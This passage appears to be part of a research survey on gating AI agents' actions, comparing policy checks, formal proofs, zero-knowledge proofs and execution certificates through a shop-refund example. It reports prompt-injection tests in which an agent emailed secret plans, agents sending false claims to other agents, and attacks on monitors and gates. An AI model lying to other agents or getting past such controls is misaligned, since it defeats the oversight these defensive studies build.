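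Several evaluators, seven in the prototype, examine the record independently. Some apply the policy or check the state of the affected systems, while others rate the risk, simulate the effects or refer the case to a person. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three kinds. Some evaluators can veto actions on protected resources. If the action gets enough approvals, a broker issues a short-lived credential for that action.

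The credential's scope must lie within the boundary B:

Scope(credential) ⪯ B

The relation ⪯ means the credential is no broader than the boundary in its actions, resources, duration or conditions. For the refund, the boundary might be "refund order 7301 within five minutes". The broker may shorten this to two minutes, or require a last check that nobody has already refunded the order. It may not add order 7302, even if every evaluator approved. If the payment provider offers only keys that allow every refund, the broker has to forward each call itself or refuse to issue a credential.

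He and Yu tested the system on 10,000 synthetic requests to a simulated cloud, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all 2,400. A policy check that left the agent's standing permissions in place let 336 through, which He and Yu attribute to outdated or missing facts. But the unsafe requests included 300 attempts to use an approval for a different action, resource or time, and in their results the policy check refused none of these. Most of the 336 may therefore be due to the broad standing permissions. A policy check that issued credentials as narrow as this system's would stop such attempts without evaluators or a Justification Proof. Using more than one evaluator did help with malformed evaluations, 61 of 200 of which would have led to an approval with a single evaluator.

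A credential for refunds on order 7301 may still allow two refunds before it expires. EBL-Core, by Wu and colleagues, prevents this. It is a profile, a set of requirements that engineers can meet with existing policy engines, and it separates the record of a decision from the authority to act on it. The record, called an Execution Release Contract, is tied to the exact refund, the policy versions, the evidence and the time. It also includes a derivation of the decision that a separate program can verify. If engineers build that derivation with an existing authorization logic, it is a formal proof.

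An issuer can use a positive record to create an Execution Grant, which the payment service must redeem before it pays. Holding the record alone does not entitle anyone to a payment. Redeeming the grant changes its status from "issued" to "consumed" in one indivisible step, so a second attempt fails. The service also checks then whether the conditions still hold, in case an approval has expired since the decision.

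EBL-Core has two layers of policy, root and operational. For a refund, the finance department's root policy might require the carrier's confirmation that the goods came back. The support department's operational policy can also require a supervisor's approval, but it cannot drop or redefine the requirement for the carrier's confirmation. Only evidence with the status "valid" counts, so the refund does not go ahead if the confirmation is missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence.

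In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant succeeded. But the grants were all in the memory of a single test program. A shop with payment servers in several cities would need the same guarantee from a distributed database, which is harder to provide. Wu and colleagues also state that EBL-Core does not ensure that the evidence is true, or that the payment service carries out the refund as approved.

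### Evidence from somebody other than the agent

An agent often learns of a supervisor's approval from another agent's message. Suppose the support agent asks a payments agent to refund 180 euros and says that the supervisor has agreed. A signature on the message shows who sent it, but a support agent that has been deceived will sign a false statement. Ghosh therefore counts a claim as proven only if it rests on records that the agent making the claim did not write.

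The agents' tool calls go through a service called the signer, which holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agents cannot write to. The signer regularly signs a hash that covers the whole log, and a short list of further hashes is enough to show that a given record belongs to it. The support agent attaches the records that back its claims. The payments agent verifies them without contacting anyone and gives each claim one of three results:

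- **Proven:** an independently written record supports the claim.
- **Unproven:** there is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or too little to decide.
- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the evidence does not verify, or it does not support the claim.

The signer marks the agent's own reports as tier T1, and marks results as T2 when they come from a gateway that ran the tool itself. An agent can't raise its report to T2 by writing "T2" in it, because the verifier reads the tier from a field that only the signer can fill in.

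Approvals need more care because an agent names its own calls. It could name a harmless file read "refund-7301-approved", have the supervisor approve the read, and then cite that approval. PCM therefore requires three connected records: the approval, the question the supervisor answered, and the call the question was about. A genuine approval can also be for a different refund, so it has to be compared with the request. An early version left this comparison to the receiver, and a receiver that relied on the overall verdict accepted a request for 50 dollars with an approval for only 5. The current version lets the sender mark an approval as covering the request, and the verifier then compares the two.

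A supervisor can also issue a grant in advance, such as one for up to 200 euros on order 7301 within the next hour. If the grant permits delegation, the support agent can pass it on with a lower limit, such as 180 euros, but not a higher one. PCM accepts each message only once, but the limit applies to each message separately. The support agent could therefore send two new messages that each ask for 180 euros, and both would satisfy the grant. To prevent this, the shop could either give every refund a unique number and have the payment service refuse repeated numbers, or use single-use grants as in EBL-Core.

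Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them lies. The verifier accepted 10 of the lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 rested on evidence that had been true earlier. In five cases the sender cited tests that had passed before a code change made them fail, and in the other five it cited a file that it had since overwritten. A supervisor's withdrawn approval could cause the same problem, because the sender chooses which records to attach and can leave out the withdrawal.

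Under A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, a receiver would have accepted all 712 lies. Ghosh also modelled six existing protocols, which let through between 504 and 712. These comparisons probably favour PCM, because Ghosh chose the kinds of lies, and built the six models from written specifications after seeing PCM's results. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve PCM. In a first run PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh then corrected several faults and ran an enlarged set. Even so, PCM missed two of the targets set in advance. It accepted some lies when the target was none, and it proved 97.4 per cent of honest claims when the target was at least 99 per cent.

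PCM can prove only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a certain web host, and that it wrote a certain file. It cannot prove that the carrier has collected the goods or that the payment went out, so for the refund it helps mainly with the supervisor's approval.

### Satisfying a policy without showing the data

Some rules depend on data that the gate should not see. Suppose the shop allows refunds above 100 euros only if the customer's fraud score at the bank is below 20. The agent is allowed to see the score but not to share it. The scheme by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández lets the agent prove that the refund satisfies this rule without disclosing the score.

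The gate sees the public statement x, and the agent keeps the private data w:

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

Here id identifies the agent, and h_q and h_c are hashes of the request and its context. The policy and its version have the identifier pid, n is a number for one use only, and t is the time. On the private side, sk is the agent's secret key, ρ a random value, attrs the private attributes such as the fraud score, and q and c the request and context themselves. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the agent knows private data for which four conditions hold:

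- sk and ρ produce id, so another agent cannot use the proof.
- q produces h_q, so a proof for 180 euros does not work for 280.
- c produces h_c, so nobody can swap the context.
- P(attrs, q, c) = 1, where P is the policy that pid identifies.

The gate itself checks that n is new and t is recent.

None of these conditions requires anyone to vouch for the attributes. An agent could enter a fraud score of 5 when the bank's figure is 60, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the policy P has to require the bank's signature on the score, which the proof can verify without revealing it. Gopalakrishna's range proof has the same limitation.

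The proof also cannot guarantee that the action carried out is the one that was approved. If the gate forwards the refund itself, it can hash the actual call and compare the result with h_q. If it only returns "permit" and another program makes the payment, that program may pay a different amount. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem that requires trusted evidence from the moment of execution.

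The prototype uses Groth16, which produces short proofs that are quick to check. Groth16 needs a setup for each encoded policy, and anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. Each proof shows that the agent holds its secret, that the proof belongs to one particular plan, and that the plan and the private attributes satisfy a policy. The prototype hashes the plan as a whole instead of separating the action from the resource. The policy is a fixed set of 531 arithmetic constraints, and the public statement contains neither a policy version nor a context. The gate checks for reuse separately. The security arguments are informal sketches, and nobody has independently audited the encoded policy.

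As with a formal proof, validity does not show that the policy is sensible. If somebody at the shop types the limit as 2,000 instead of 200, or a programmer makes a mistake encoding the right limit, the agent can produce a valid proof for a refund of 1,800 euros. Verifying the proof again will not reveal the mistake, so somebody has to review the policy and its encoding. Correcting a limit built into the constraints means recompiling them and giving the gate a new verification key.

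### Certifying what has happened

A proof or grant made beforehand cannot show that 180 euros, and not 280, left the shop's account. *Proof of Execution* addresses the period after the decision. It represents a run by a contract, a log of signed events, and the material needed to replay it, such as software versions and the answers that tools returned. (This contract lists what an agent may do and until when, unlike the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, which describe acceptable outcomes.) A validator checks that the run is well formed and that five conditions hold:

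1. The run began with a permission under a contract that was in force.
2. Every event that changed something refers to a permission from the gateway that covers it.
3. No change followed from a refused request.
4. The log's signatures and chain of hashes are intact.
5. The replay material matches the hashes in the events.

If the run passes, the gateway signs an Execution Attestation Certificate. Suppose the gateway refused a 250-euro refund, but the log contains a payment that resulted from the refused request. The third condition fails, so the run gets no certificate, although the money has already been paid. If the scheduling software waits for the certificate, it can still block the next step, such as closing the customer's complaint.

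The second condition, as Rhodes and Kang define it, compares the kind of action with the permission's scope. If the kind is just "refund", a permission given for 180 euros also covers a refund of 280 euros, so the shop would have to include the amount in the definition of the kind.

The validator cannot detect a payment that is missing from the log. Rhodes and Kang therefore give only one component the credentials to make changes, and require it to get the recorder's acknowledgement before it acts. Every payment then has a log entry, but an entry doesn't prove that the payment was made, because the component may crash before it pays, so the shop still needs the payment service's receipt.

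Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a run can pass validation and still break one of the guarantees:

P(failure) ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term is the chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. The other terms are the chances that an effect is not logged, that an input is not declared, and that the recorder's clock malfunctions. Stronger signatures do not reduce these three, which depend on how carefully a company runs its systems. In the tests, the validator rejected every run with an injected bypass or an altered log. Rhodes and Kang point out that this result follows from the design and confirms that the mechanism works, but does not show that a deployment is secure.

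A customer whose refund the agent refused may want evidence that people outside the company will accept. *Certificate of Action* proposes to build such evidence from the infrastructure of legally recognized electronic signatures. The proposed certificate combines X.509 certificates, trusted timestamps and signature formats from ETSI, a European standards body, and ties a decision to its reasoning, policy and scope of authority at the moment of execution. People could then cite the certificate when they contest or rely on an agent's decision.

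The timestamp is useful here because an outside service signs a hash of the record together with the time. If the shop first recorded "order too old" and later changed the reason to "goods damaged", the altered record would no longer match the signed hash. But a language model's written reasoning may not be what led to its decision, so an unaltered record can still give the wrong reason.

### What signatures and proofs establish

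A valid signature shows that someone holding a certain key signed exactly these data and that nobody has altered them since, but the signer may not be the key's rightful owner. In PCM, one key signs messages, grants and the state of the log, so a thief who obtains it can forge both a supervisor's grant and the records behind it.

A signature doesn't establish that a statement is true or that a request is permitted. The carrier can sign a statement that it has collected the goods when the box was empty, and the support agent can validly sign a request for 250 euros that the policy forbids. Establishing permission requires applying a rule to the signed request, as in line 7 of the refund proof. A zero-knowledge proof can include this step and show that the request satisfies the encoded rule, but it is no more reliable than the inputs and the rule.

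These differences matter for the questions that Wang's PCAA leaves open. PCAA's completeness score gives every receipt the same weight, whoever wrote it. PCM would distinguish the gateway's report of a tool call from the agent's own. PCAA also accepts a plain hash as its integrity material, so an insider can replace a record and its hash together. The outside timestamp in *Certificate of Action* would expose this. PCM's optional witnesses would too, because they are independent parties who sign the log's state only if it agrees with what they saw before.

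Wang leaves stronger cryptographic verification to later versions, and a replay in PCAA repeats any error in the guard. EBL-Core's derivation lets a separate program check whether the policy led to the decision, and the zero-knowledge scheme allows the same check when some of the data must stay private. Zhou's certificate covers the case where the agent asking for today's refund has different tools from the agent the shop approved. PCAA may record this change but has no rule for acting on it.

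In PCAA's later papers, the fingerprint includes the runtime's name, which also makes it hard to recognize the same action in two runtimes. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft for an internet standard, uses a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required scope and the time. Two governance programs that evaluate the same refund can issue receipts with matching hashes, whichever runtime the agent uses. The hashes differ if the programs record different times. The amount is not a separate input, so requests for 180 and 280 euros with the same timestamp produce the same hash unless the shop includes the amount in the scope.

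## What a proof should be compared with, and what to measure

Most of the schemes described so far did well in their own tests, but few of those tests compared them with a good policy check, and several compared them with an agent that had no gate. In one test by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent had to summarize a document containing hidden instructions to email top-secret plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a prompt telling it not to leak data, but never sent them when FORGE checked each action, under any of three configurations. FORGE's gate works out its own grounds, so this improvement did not come from attaching proofs to actions. If the gate had also required a proof for each email, the comparison would have shown the same improvement, and readers could easily have credited it to the proofs.

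A comparison with a weak gate is equally flattering. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) study approvals that go out of date. In their example, an insurer's agent approves a claim of 4,800 dollars under a limit of 5,000, and a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars before the payment goes out. Their controller cancels an approval when a fact it depends on changes. In 42 scripted cases, it caught all 15 approvals that later became invalid. The gate they compared it with caught none, because they had built it never to recheck an approval. They acknowledge this and add that a policy check at the moment of payment could detect many of the same changes.

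### Two papers that name the missing comparison

He and Yu (2026) concede this gap in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, for a scheme closer to carried proofs. An agent that runs for months rewrites its own memory and beliefs. Their verifier accepts a new version of this state only if signed evidence shows that someone with the right authority made the change and that the change follows the policy. The verifier gave the expected answer on all 576 synthetic cases. A method that measured the textual similarity of the old and new states accepted 60 per cent of the invalid changes, and one that checked only where the new state came from accepted 80 per cent.

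Neither of these methods applied the whole policy, so they had little chance of doing better. He and Yu call them "restricted diagnostic proxies". They call a policy-aware log with authorization, replay and equivalent validators "a necessary comparison", but they have not made that comparison. Such a log would hold the same evidence and apply the same rules, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the form of evidence they propose.

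Ciliberto and colleagues also call for a comparison with other safeguards, but place it outside the scope of their paper. They add two things to the measures already mentioned: adversarial examples that distinguish what the parties intended from what merely complies with the contract, and the resources needed to write the contract and run the control routine. Combining published results cannot provide the comparison because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out, each of these enforcement systems was introduced with its own benchmark.

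### Four matched arms

A fair experiment would give the shop's support agent the same tasks under four arrangements, or arms.

| Arm | What happens when the agent requests a refund | What the shop stores |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The refund runs | An ordinary log |
| Policy check | The gate evaluates the rules, then pays or refuses | The same log |
| Policy check plus evidence record | The gate decides in the same way | The log and a certificate like PCAA's |
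| Formal proof | The gate pays only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the same rules permit the refund | The log and the proof |

Comparing log only with the policy check shows the benefit of having a gate. An evidence record does not affect the decision, so adding one should not change the number of harmful refunds. Its benefit should appear in audits and in the search for faults. Comparing the formal proof with the plain policy check isolates the effect of requiring the agent to carry a proof.

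Comparing the formal proof with the evidence record shows which helps an auditor more. The comparison cannot explain a difference in harm, because the two arms differ both in how the gate decides and in what the shop stores. The evaluation of *Metis* (2026), a system that controls agents' access to tools, had the same problem. It removed two protections at once, so it could not show what each contributed. To learn whether a proof helps an auditor who already has an evidence record, the experimenters would have to give some auditors both.

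A fifth arm based on *LEANGUARD* (2026) would be useful if the budget allows it. *LEANGUARD* writes its rules in Lean and checks proofs about them when somebody builds the policy, so the agent needs no proof to make a tool call. This arm would separate the benefit of verifying the rules from the benefit of proving each action.

The arms must enforce the same policy, which is hard to ensure when one gate's policy is written as rules and another's as logic. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to check. Its monitor runs in Python, and an auditor's version of the policy is written in Rego, a language for access rules. The two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test traces. The shop could likewise run its two gates on past requests, with an expert supplying the proofs so that a missing proof is not mistaken for a difference in policy.

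The gates being compared should also receive the same facts. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares its own gate, which remembers earlier requests, with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Without a history of requests, Open Policy Agent allowed all ten repeated transfers. When it was given the same history from outside, its results came close to the other gate's, though the paper fairly points out that somebody then has to keep that history correct. If only the formal proof arm has the record that the shop already refunded order 7301, the experiment measures the value of having that record.

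The tasks could be set up as in *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), which compared several interfaces through which an agent can configure a computer network. It kept the language model, prompt and step limit the same and replayed the same faults for each interface. However, the network kept customers apart, so no agent damaged another customer's service through any interface, and the experiment could not show which interface was safest. The log-only arm guards against this problem. If the agent does no harm in that arm, as GPT-5.5 did none on AgentDojo, the tasks are too easy to reveal a benefit from any gate.

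### What to count

Each claimed benefit needs its own measure, because a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Security | Share of attacked tasks in which a harmful action ran |
| Low delay | Added time per completed task |
| Audit | Auditor's minutes per case, and share of cases judged correctly |
| Replanning | Share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes after a refusal |
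| Fault localization | Share of failed runs in which an investigator names the faulty step |
| No needless blocking | Share of legitimate actions that the gate refuses |

Experimenters have to define harm independently of the policy, because otherwise a sound gate automatically scores zero for harmful actions. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) calls its own evidence-checking gate's score of zero "a design property" and treats the measured errors of the programs supplying the evidence as more informative. Under an independent definition, an undeserved refund of 180 euros is harmful even if the policy allows it, while a refused request for 250 euros is not, since no money left the shop.

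The agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) runs agents in simulated email, calendar and document services and checks their work by comparing the databases before and after each task. A simulated shop would allow the same comparison, and the log-only arm could pay out bad refunds without losing real money.

Added time per completed task is the total time spent on all tasks divided by the number completed, minus the same figure for log only. Suppose the agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in 450 minutes under log only, or 5 minutes per completed task. If it completes 80 in 500 minutes with a gate, that rises to 6.25 minutes, so the gate adds 1.25 minutes per completed task. Timing only the check would leave out failed tasks and any extra work the agent does after being blocked. FORGE usually decided in under a millisecond on customer-service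 tasks, but in the email test it lengthened runs by 35 to 104 per cent, partly because blocked agents made further calls to the language model.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) divides an audit into reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An auditor could receive a disputed refund and answer one question about each of these tasks. An auditor who has already judged a case can't judge it afresh, so the experimenters should assign cases and arms to auditors at random. To test fault localization, the experimenters can plant a known fault, such as a wrong order date or an amount that changes after approval, and ask auditors which step went wrong.

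An evaluation should report recovery as a count as well as a percentage. If a gate refuses 40 legitimate refunds and the agent later completes 30 of them, the recovery rate is 75 per cent, but ten customers are left without their money. If a gate refuses four and the agent later completes two, the rate is only 50 per cent, but only two customers are left without their money.

The last measure keeps a gate that blocks everything from scoring best, and it matters for less extreme gates too. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) added a fixed rule-based controller to a language model that made compliance and risk decisions. The controller changed 401 of 600 decisions. It corrected 181, made 137 right decisions wrong, and replaced 83 wrong answers with other wrong answers. Counting only the corrections would have made the controller look far better than it was. A gate can also avoid refusing anything by sending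 every difficult case to a person, so the experiment should report those cases and the reviewers' time separately. In the test by Bhadane and colleagues, the share of actions sent to a person rose from 11.6 to 32.6 per cent.

### The break-even condition

Carrying proofs pays if

H + A + R > S + F + C + M + L

The left side contains the expected harm avoided (H) and the savings in audit (A) and recovery (R). The right side contains the costs of specifying what to prove (S) and of finding (F), checking (C) and storing (M) the proofs, and the value of lost legitimate work (L). Every term is a difference from the policy check over the same period.

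Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month. An error in its policy check lets through three that the policy forbids, and a gate that requires a formal proof would block them. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Monthly figures | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 3 refunds of 150 euros | 450 |
| Audit savings | 40 disputes, each 6 minutes shorter, at 60 euros an hour | 240 |
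| Recovery savings | 50 refused requests that the agent now repairs without staff, at 4 euros | 200 |
| **Total benefit** | | **890** |
| Specifying | 12,000 euros spread over two years | 500 |
| Finding proofs | 10,000 at 2 cents | 200 |
| Checking and storing | 10,000 at 0.1 cents | 10 |
| Lost legitimate work | 50 permitted refunds without a proof in time, at 6 euros of staff time | 300 |
| **Total cost** | | **1,010** |

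The shop would lose 120 euros a month. It would break even if the average bad refund cost 190 euros instead of 150. If an evidence record shortened the disputes by the same six minutes, the shop could get that saving without proofs, and the loss attributable to the proofs would be 360 euros a month.

Comparing the formal proof with log only, instead of with the policy check, reverses the result. If log only would pay 80 forbidden refunds a month, the proof appears to prevent 12,000 euros of harm, although the policy check already stops 77 of the 80. Recovery savings should likewise include only requests that the policy check would also have refused. Rescuing a refund that the check would have paid at once saves nothing, so counting it inflates the savings.

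### How many trials are enough

Three bad refunds in 10,000 requests are very hard to detect in a test. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent trials, none of which failed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
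|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 96 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Wang's perfect score on 96 traces is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent if the traces are independent. If the four copies of each seed always give the same result, as the ablations suggest, the test contains only 24 independent trials and the bound rises to 12 per cent. If the copies are partly dependent, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of copies per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four copies and a correlation of 0.5, the 96 traces are equivalent to about 38 independent trials, and the bound is 7.5 per cent.

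The bound is even looser for the actions that matter most, those that should be blocked. Blocking was the correct decision in only 24 of the 96 traces, and those 24 probably come from six seeds. A gate that blocks all 24 could still let through up to 12 per cent of such actions, or up to 39 per cent if the copies of each seed add no information.

The Cognitive Continuity Test has the same weakness. Its verifier rejected all 240 invalid changes in the main test set, but those changes came from eight simulated agents. He and Yu warn that cases from the same agent are not independent, and that their intervals of exactly 0 or 100 per cent do not bound the error rate elsewhere.

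When two arms run on the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more efficient than comparing their averages, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences. Only tasks on which their results differ help show which arm is better. In one experiment by Bracciale and colleagues, one interface succeeded on all six versions of a task and the other failed on all six. If the interfaces were equally good, the probability of all six differences favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Five such differences would not have met the usual 5 per cent threshold.

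A policy check and a formal proof based on the same rules should rarely disagree about a harmful action. If the proof stops a harmful action that the policy check misses in one of every 100 attacked tasks, experimenters need about 600 attacked tasks to expect six disagreements. They could save effort by planting errors in the policy check. That would show whether a proof catches such errors, but not how often they occur in practice, which the break-even condition depends on.

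## Security: which harmful actions a proof stops that a policy check does not

Suppose a customer falsely writes that the carrier has collected the goods from order 7301, and the support agent requests a refund of 180 euros. The refund goes through if there is no gate, or if the gate accepts the agent's claim about the collection, because 180 euros is below the 200-euro limit. If the gate checks with the carrier, it blocks the refund. Requiring a formal proof as well would not change the outcome, because the proof would need the carrier's signed confirmation as a premise, and the carrier would not sign it.

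A system can prevent harm because it has a gate, because the gate has good facts, or because actions carry proofs. Three systems from 2026 issue certificates or permits for an agent's actions, and their papers report large security gains. In the experiments, these gains come from the gate and its facts, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of a carried proof.

### False beliefs about a web page

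An agent that works from screenshots and web pages can do harm without obeying a malicious instruction, for example if it mistakes another site's payment page for that of the user's bank. *Hallucination as Exploit* proposes evidence-carrying multimodal agents (ECA) to address this. Each type of action has a list of facts that must hold. For a click, the button must exist at that position, fit the user's task and come from a safe source. Three small programs look for these facts in the page's code, in the text visible in the screenshot, and in the description that browsers provide for screen readers. They record each finding in a certificate, along with its source, a confidence level and a trust label. The gate allows the click only if acceptable certificates cover every fact on the list.

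The main test covered 500 tasks in which the agent made 1,103 claims that mattered for an action and had no trustworthy support. Without a defence, all 1,103 led to an unsafe action. When a prompt told the agent to be careful, 547 did (49.6 per cent), and with ECA's gate none did. ECA adds both a gate and independent facts, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Another test replayed 7,488 tasks, 4,805 of them unsafe, through several weakened versions of ECA. In one version, the language model wrote its own certificates. Every unsafe action went through, even though the gate and the certificate format stayed the same. The certificates therefore gave no protection unless somebody other than the agent had checked the facts. Every unsafe action also went through when the gate had certificates but no list of the facts each action needs, and when it ignored the trust labels.

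None of the versions passed the three programs' findings directly to an ordinary policy check. Such a check would give the same verdicts as ECA if it applied the same list, because the verdict depends only on the findings and their labels. The closest thing to a policy check in the evaluation was a guard "in the style of" Progent, which let through 7 of 30 unsafe actions designed to fool it. But a language model made that guard's decisions, whereas Progent's own gate evaluates fixed rules.

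The gate's success depended heavily on the quality of the facts it used. When the gate used only one of the three programs, 40 per cent of the attacks that planted a false belief succeeded. When it used all three, it stopped all 140 unsafe actions in the same set of tasks. Attacks aimed at the programs got past the gate in 15 per cent of 1,500 attempts. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attempts succeeded. In a separate stress test, attackers who could delete or rename the data fields that the programs read succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts.

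### A guarantee for one configuration and tests of another

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a gate that makes two checks just before each tool call. The first, path confinement, keeps a graph of which data influenced which calls. If untrusted text or a secret could reach a dangerous effect, this check proposes cutting the connection, usually by blocking the call. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request permits. The gate, rather than the agent, produces certificates for both checks, and a separate program recomputes them.

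The guarantees belong to a configuration called PACE-C, in which the call that finally runs must preserve the cut and pass the effect check. All the experiments use another configuration, PACE-P, which is more permissive in three ways:

- It can restore a call that path confinement has blocked, if the effect check accepts the call.
- It can repair a call in a way declared beforehand and send the repaired call without checking it again.
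- It can release a reversible call with little impact even if the call fails the check on authority or budget.

Li and colleagues acknowledge these differences and limit their theorems accordingly. The test results therefore do not measure PACE-C, and the theorems do not cover every call in the tests. In one benchmark, path confinement proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. The agent could still complete tasks because the effect check restored blocked calls, but restoring them gave up the separation that the cut would have guaranteed.

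Li and colleagues compared PACE-P with published defences on eight benchmarks and three language models. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. They also ran an adaptive search, which adjusts its attacks in response to the defence, on 30 targets outside the user's request. The search succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE-P.

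To find out which part was responsible, they ran eight versions of the system on the same 1,167 cases. These are the results for two of the benchmarks:

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Path confinement only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
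| Complete PACE-P | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute most of the security to the effect check and find no security benefit unique to the full combination. The effect check is a policy check because the gate computes it itself. The experiment did not include a version that kept both checks and removed only the certificates, so it cannot show whether the certificates stopped any attack.

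### Changes that nobody approved

A permitted call can still do more than anyone intended. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database contains a trigger, a routine that runs automatically after certain changes, and this trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the command inside a transaction that it holds open so it can still undo everything. It then lists the changes the command made and compares them with the approved ones. It makes the changes permanent only if the list is complete and the two match.

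In one experiment, the submitted command stayed the same while hidden triggers added a change, removed a row or altered a value. A monitor that applied rules to the command's text accepted all 27 faulty runs, although in a separate test it had rejected all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the text. EffectMatch rejected all 27 because it used information available only after the command had run. Zhang and colleagues observe that an ordinary check at the end of the transaction could also reject the extra change, given the same approved result and the same complete observations.

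They then removed parts of EffectMatch and, for each part, injected a fault that it should catch. Each row below covers 20 runs, and the complete system stopped the fault in all of them.

| Part removed | Injected fault | Result without the part |
|---|---|---|
| Binding of the permit to the checked result | After the check, a version of the invoice marked "cancelled" replaces the one marked "paid" | 20 wrong versions saved |
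| Fresh capture of the database's permissions | An account gains a new permission after the first capture | 20 results saved under an outdated certificate |
| Single use of an approval | Somebody submits the same approval again | 20 duplicate effects |
| Check on who issued the approval | The approval comes from an untrusted source | 20 approvals accepted |

The runs within each row repeat one constructed case, so they show that the part is needed against this fault, but not how often the fault occurs. In the second row, the saved data were correct, but there was no assurance that EffectMatch had seen every change. All four parts compare or look up something at the gate, and a policy check can do the same, as one did in Wang's test of ZeroGate.

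Another experiment is directly relevant to proofs made before an action. It used 38 pairs of runs, one clean and one with a hidden harmful effect, that looked identical before execution. A gate that decides in advance must treat both runs in a pair the same way, so it admits as many harmful runs as clean ones. A language model acting as approver admitted 8 of the 38 clean runs and stopped 30 of the 38 harmful ones. A comparison after execution classified all 76 runs correctly.

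A formal proof has the same limit. If the tool's model includes the trigger's possible change, the agent cannot prove that either run in a pair is safe, and the gate refuses all 38 clean runs. If the model omits the change, the agent can prove both runs safe, and all 38 harmful runs go ahead. Checking afterwards prevents harm only if the gate can withhold the result. Once a remote service has paid out money, Zhang and colleagues' system can stop the steps that depend on the payment, but not the payment itself.

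### How a valid proof fails to protect

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. All three keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
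| Code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| The proven protocols | 0 |

They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. The proofs held for what they covered, but the assumptions around them failed. One server relied on the operating system always delivering a client's request in one piece, and it crashed when half a request arrived. Another depended on a reliable network, so when the network delivered an old update twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

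Later evidence fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions. In a test described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), an AI agent attacked a compression program that other agents had written and verified. In 105 million automated runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find one in the runtime that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a file reader that nobody had verified.

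The gate that checks an agent's proofs has similar weak points. Six of them matter for the refund:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does it also defeat a policy check? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The policy doesn't require the goods to come back | Yes |
| Wrong tool model | The refund tool also issues a voucher, which its model omits | Yes, if the rules rely on the same description |
| Facts change after the check | An employee refunds the order by hand before the agent's payment goes out | Yes |
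| Reused proof | Somebody sends the valid package twice | Yes, unless the check looks up earlier refunds |
| Path around the gate | The agent has a password for the payment provider's website | Yes |
| Checker bug | The checker accepts an invalid proof | No, though a bug in the rule evaluator can do similar harm |

**Wrong specifications** are hard to notice because the gate checks only the conditions that someone wrote down. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, a language model listed the facts that 12 unfamiliar tools require. The model found only 46 per cent of the 50 facts that experts had listed, and the list became complete only after attack tests and an expert's review. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes errors in the specifications of a C library that Amazon had verified. Its report of one bug led Amazon to audit related code and find many similar problems.

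In mathematics, failed proof attempts sometimes reveal that a specification is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three incorrect formal statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs until a person found counterexamples. Proofs from a bad refund policy succeed without difficulty, so they don't reveal that the policy is wrong.

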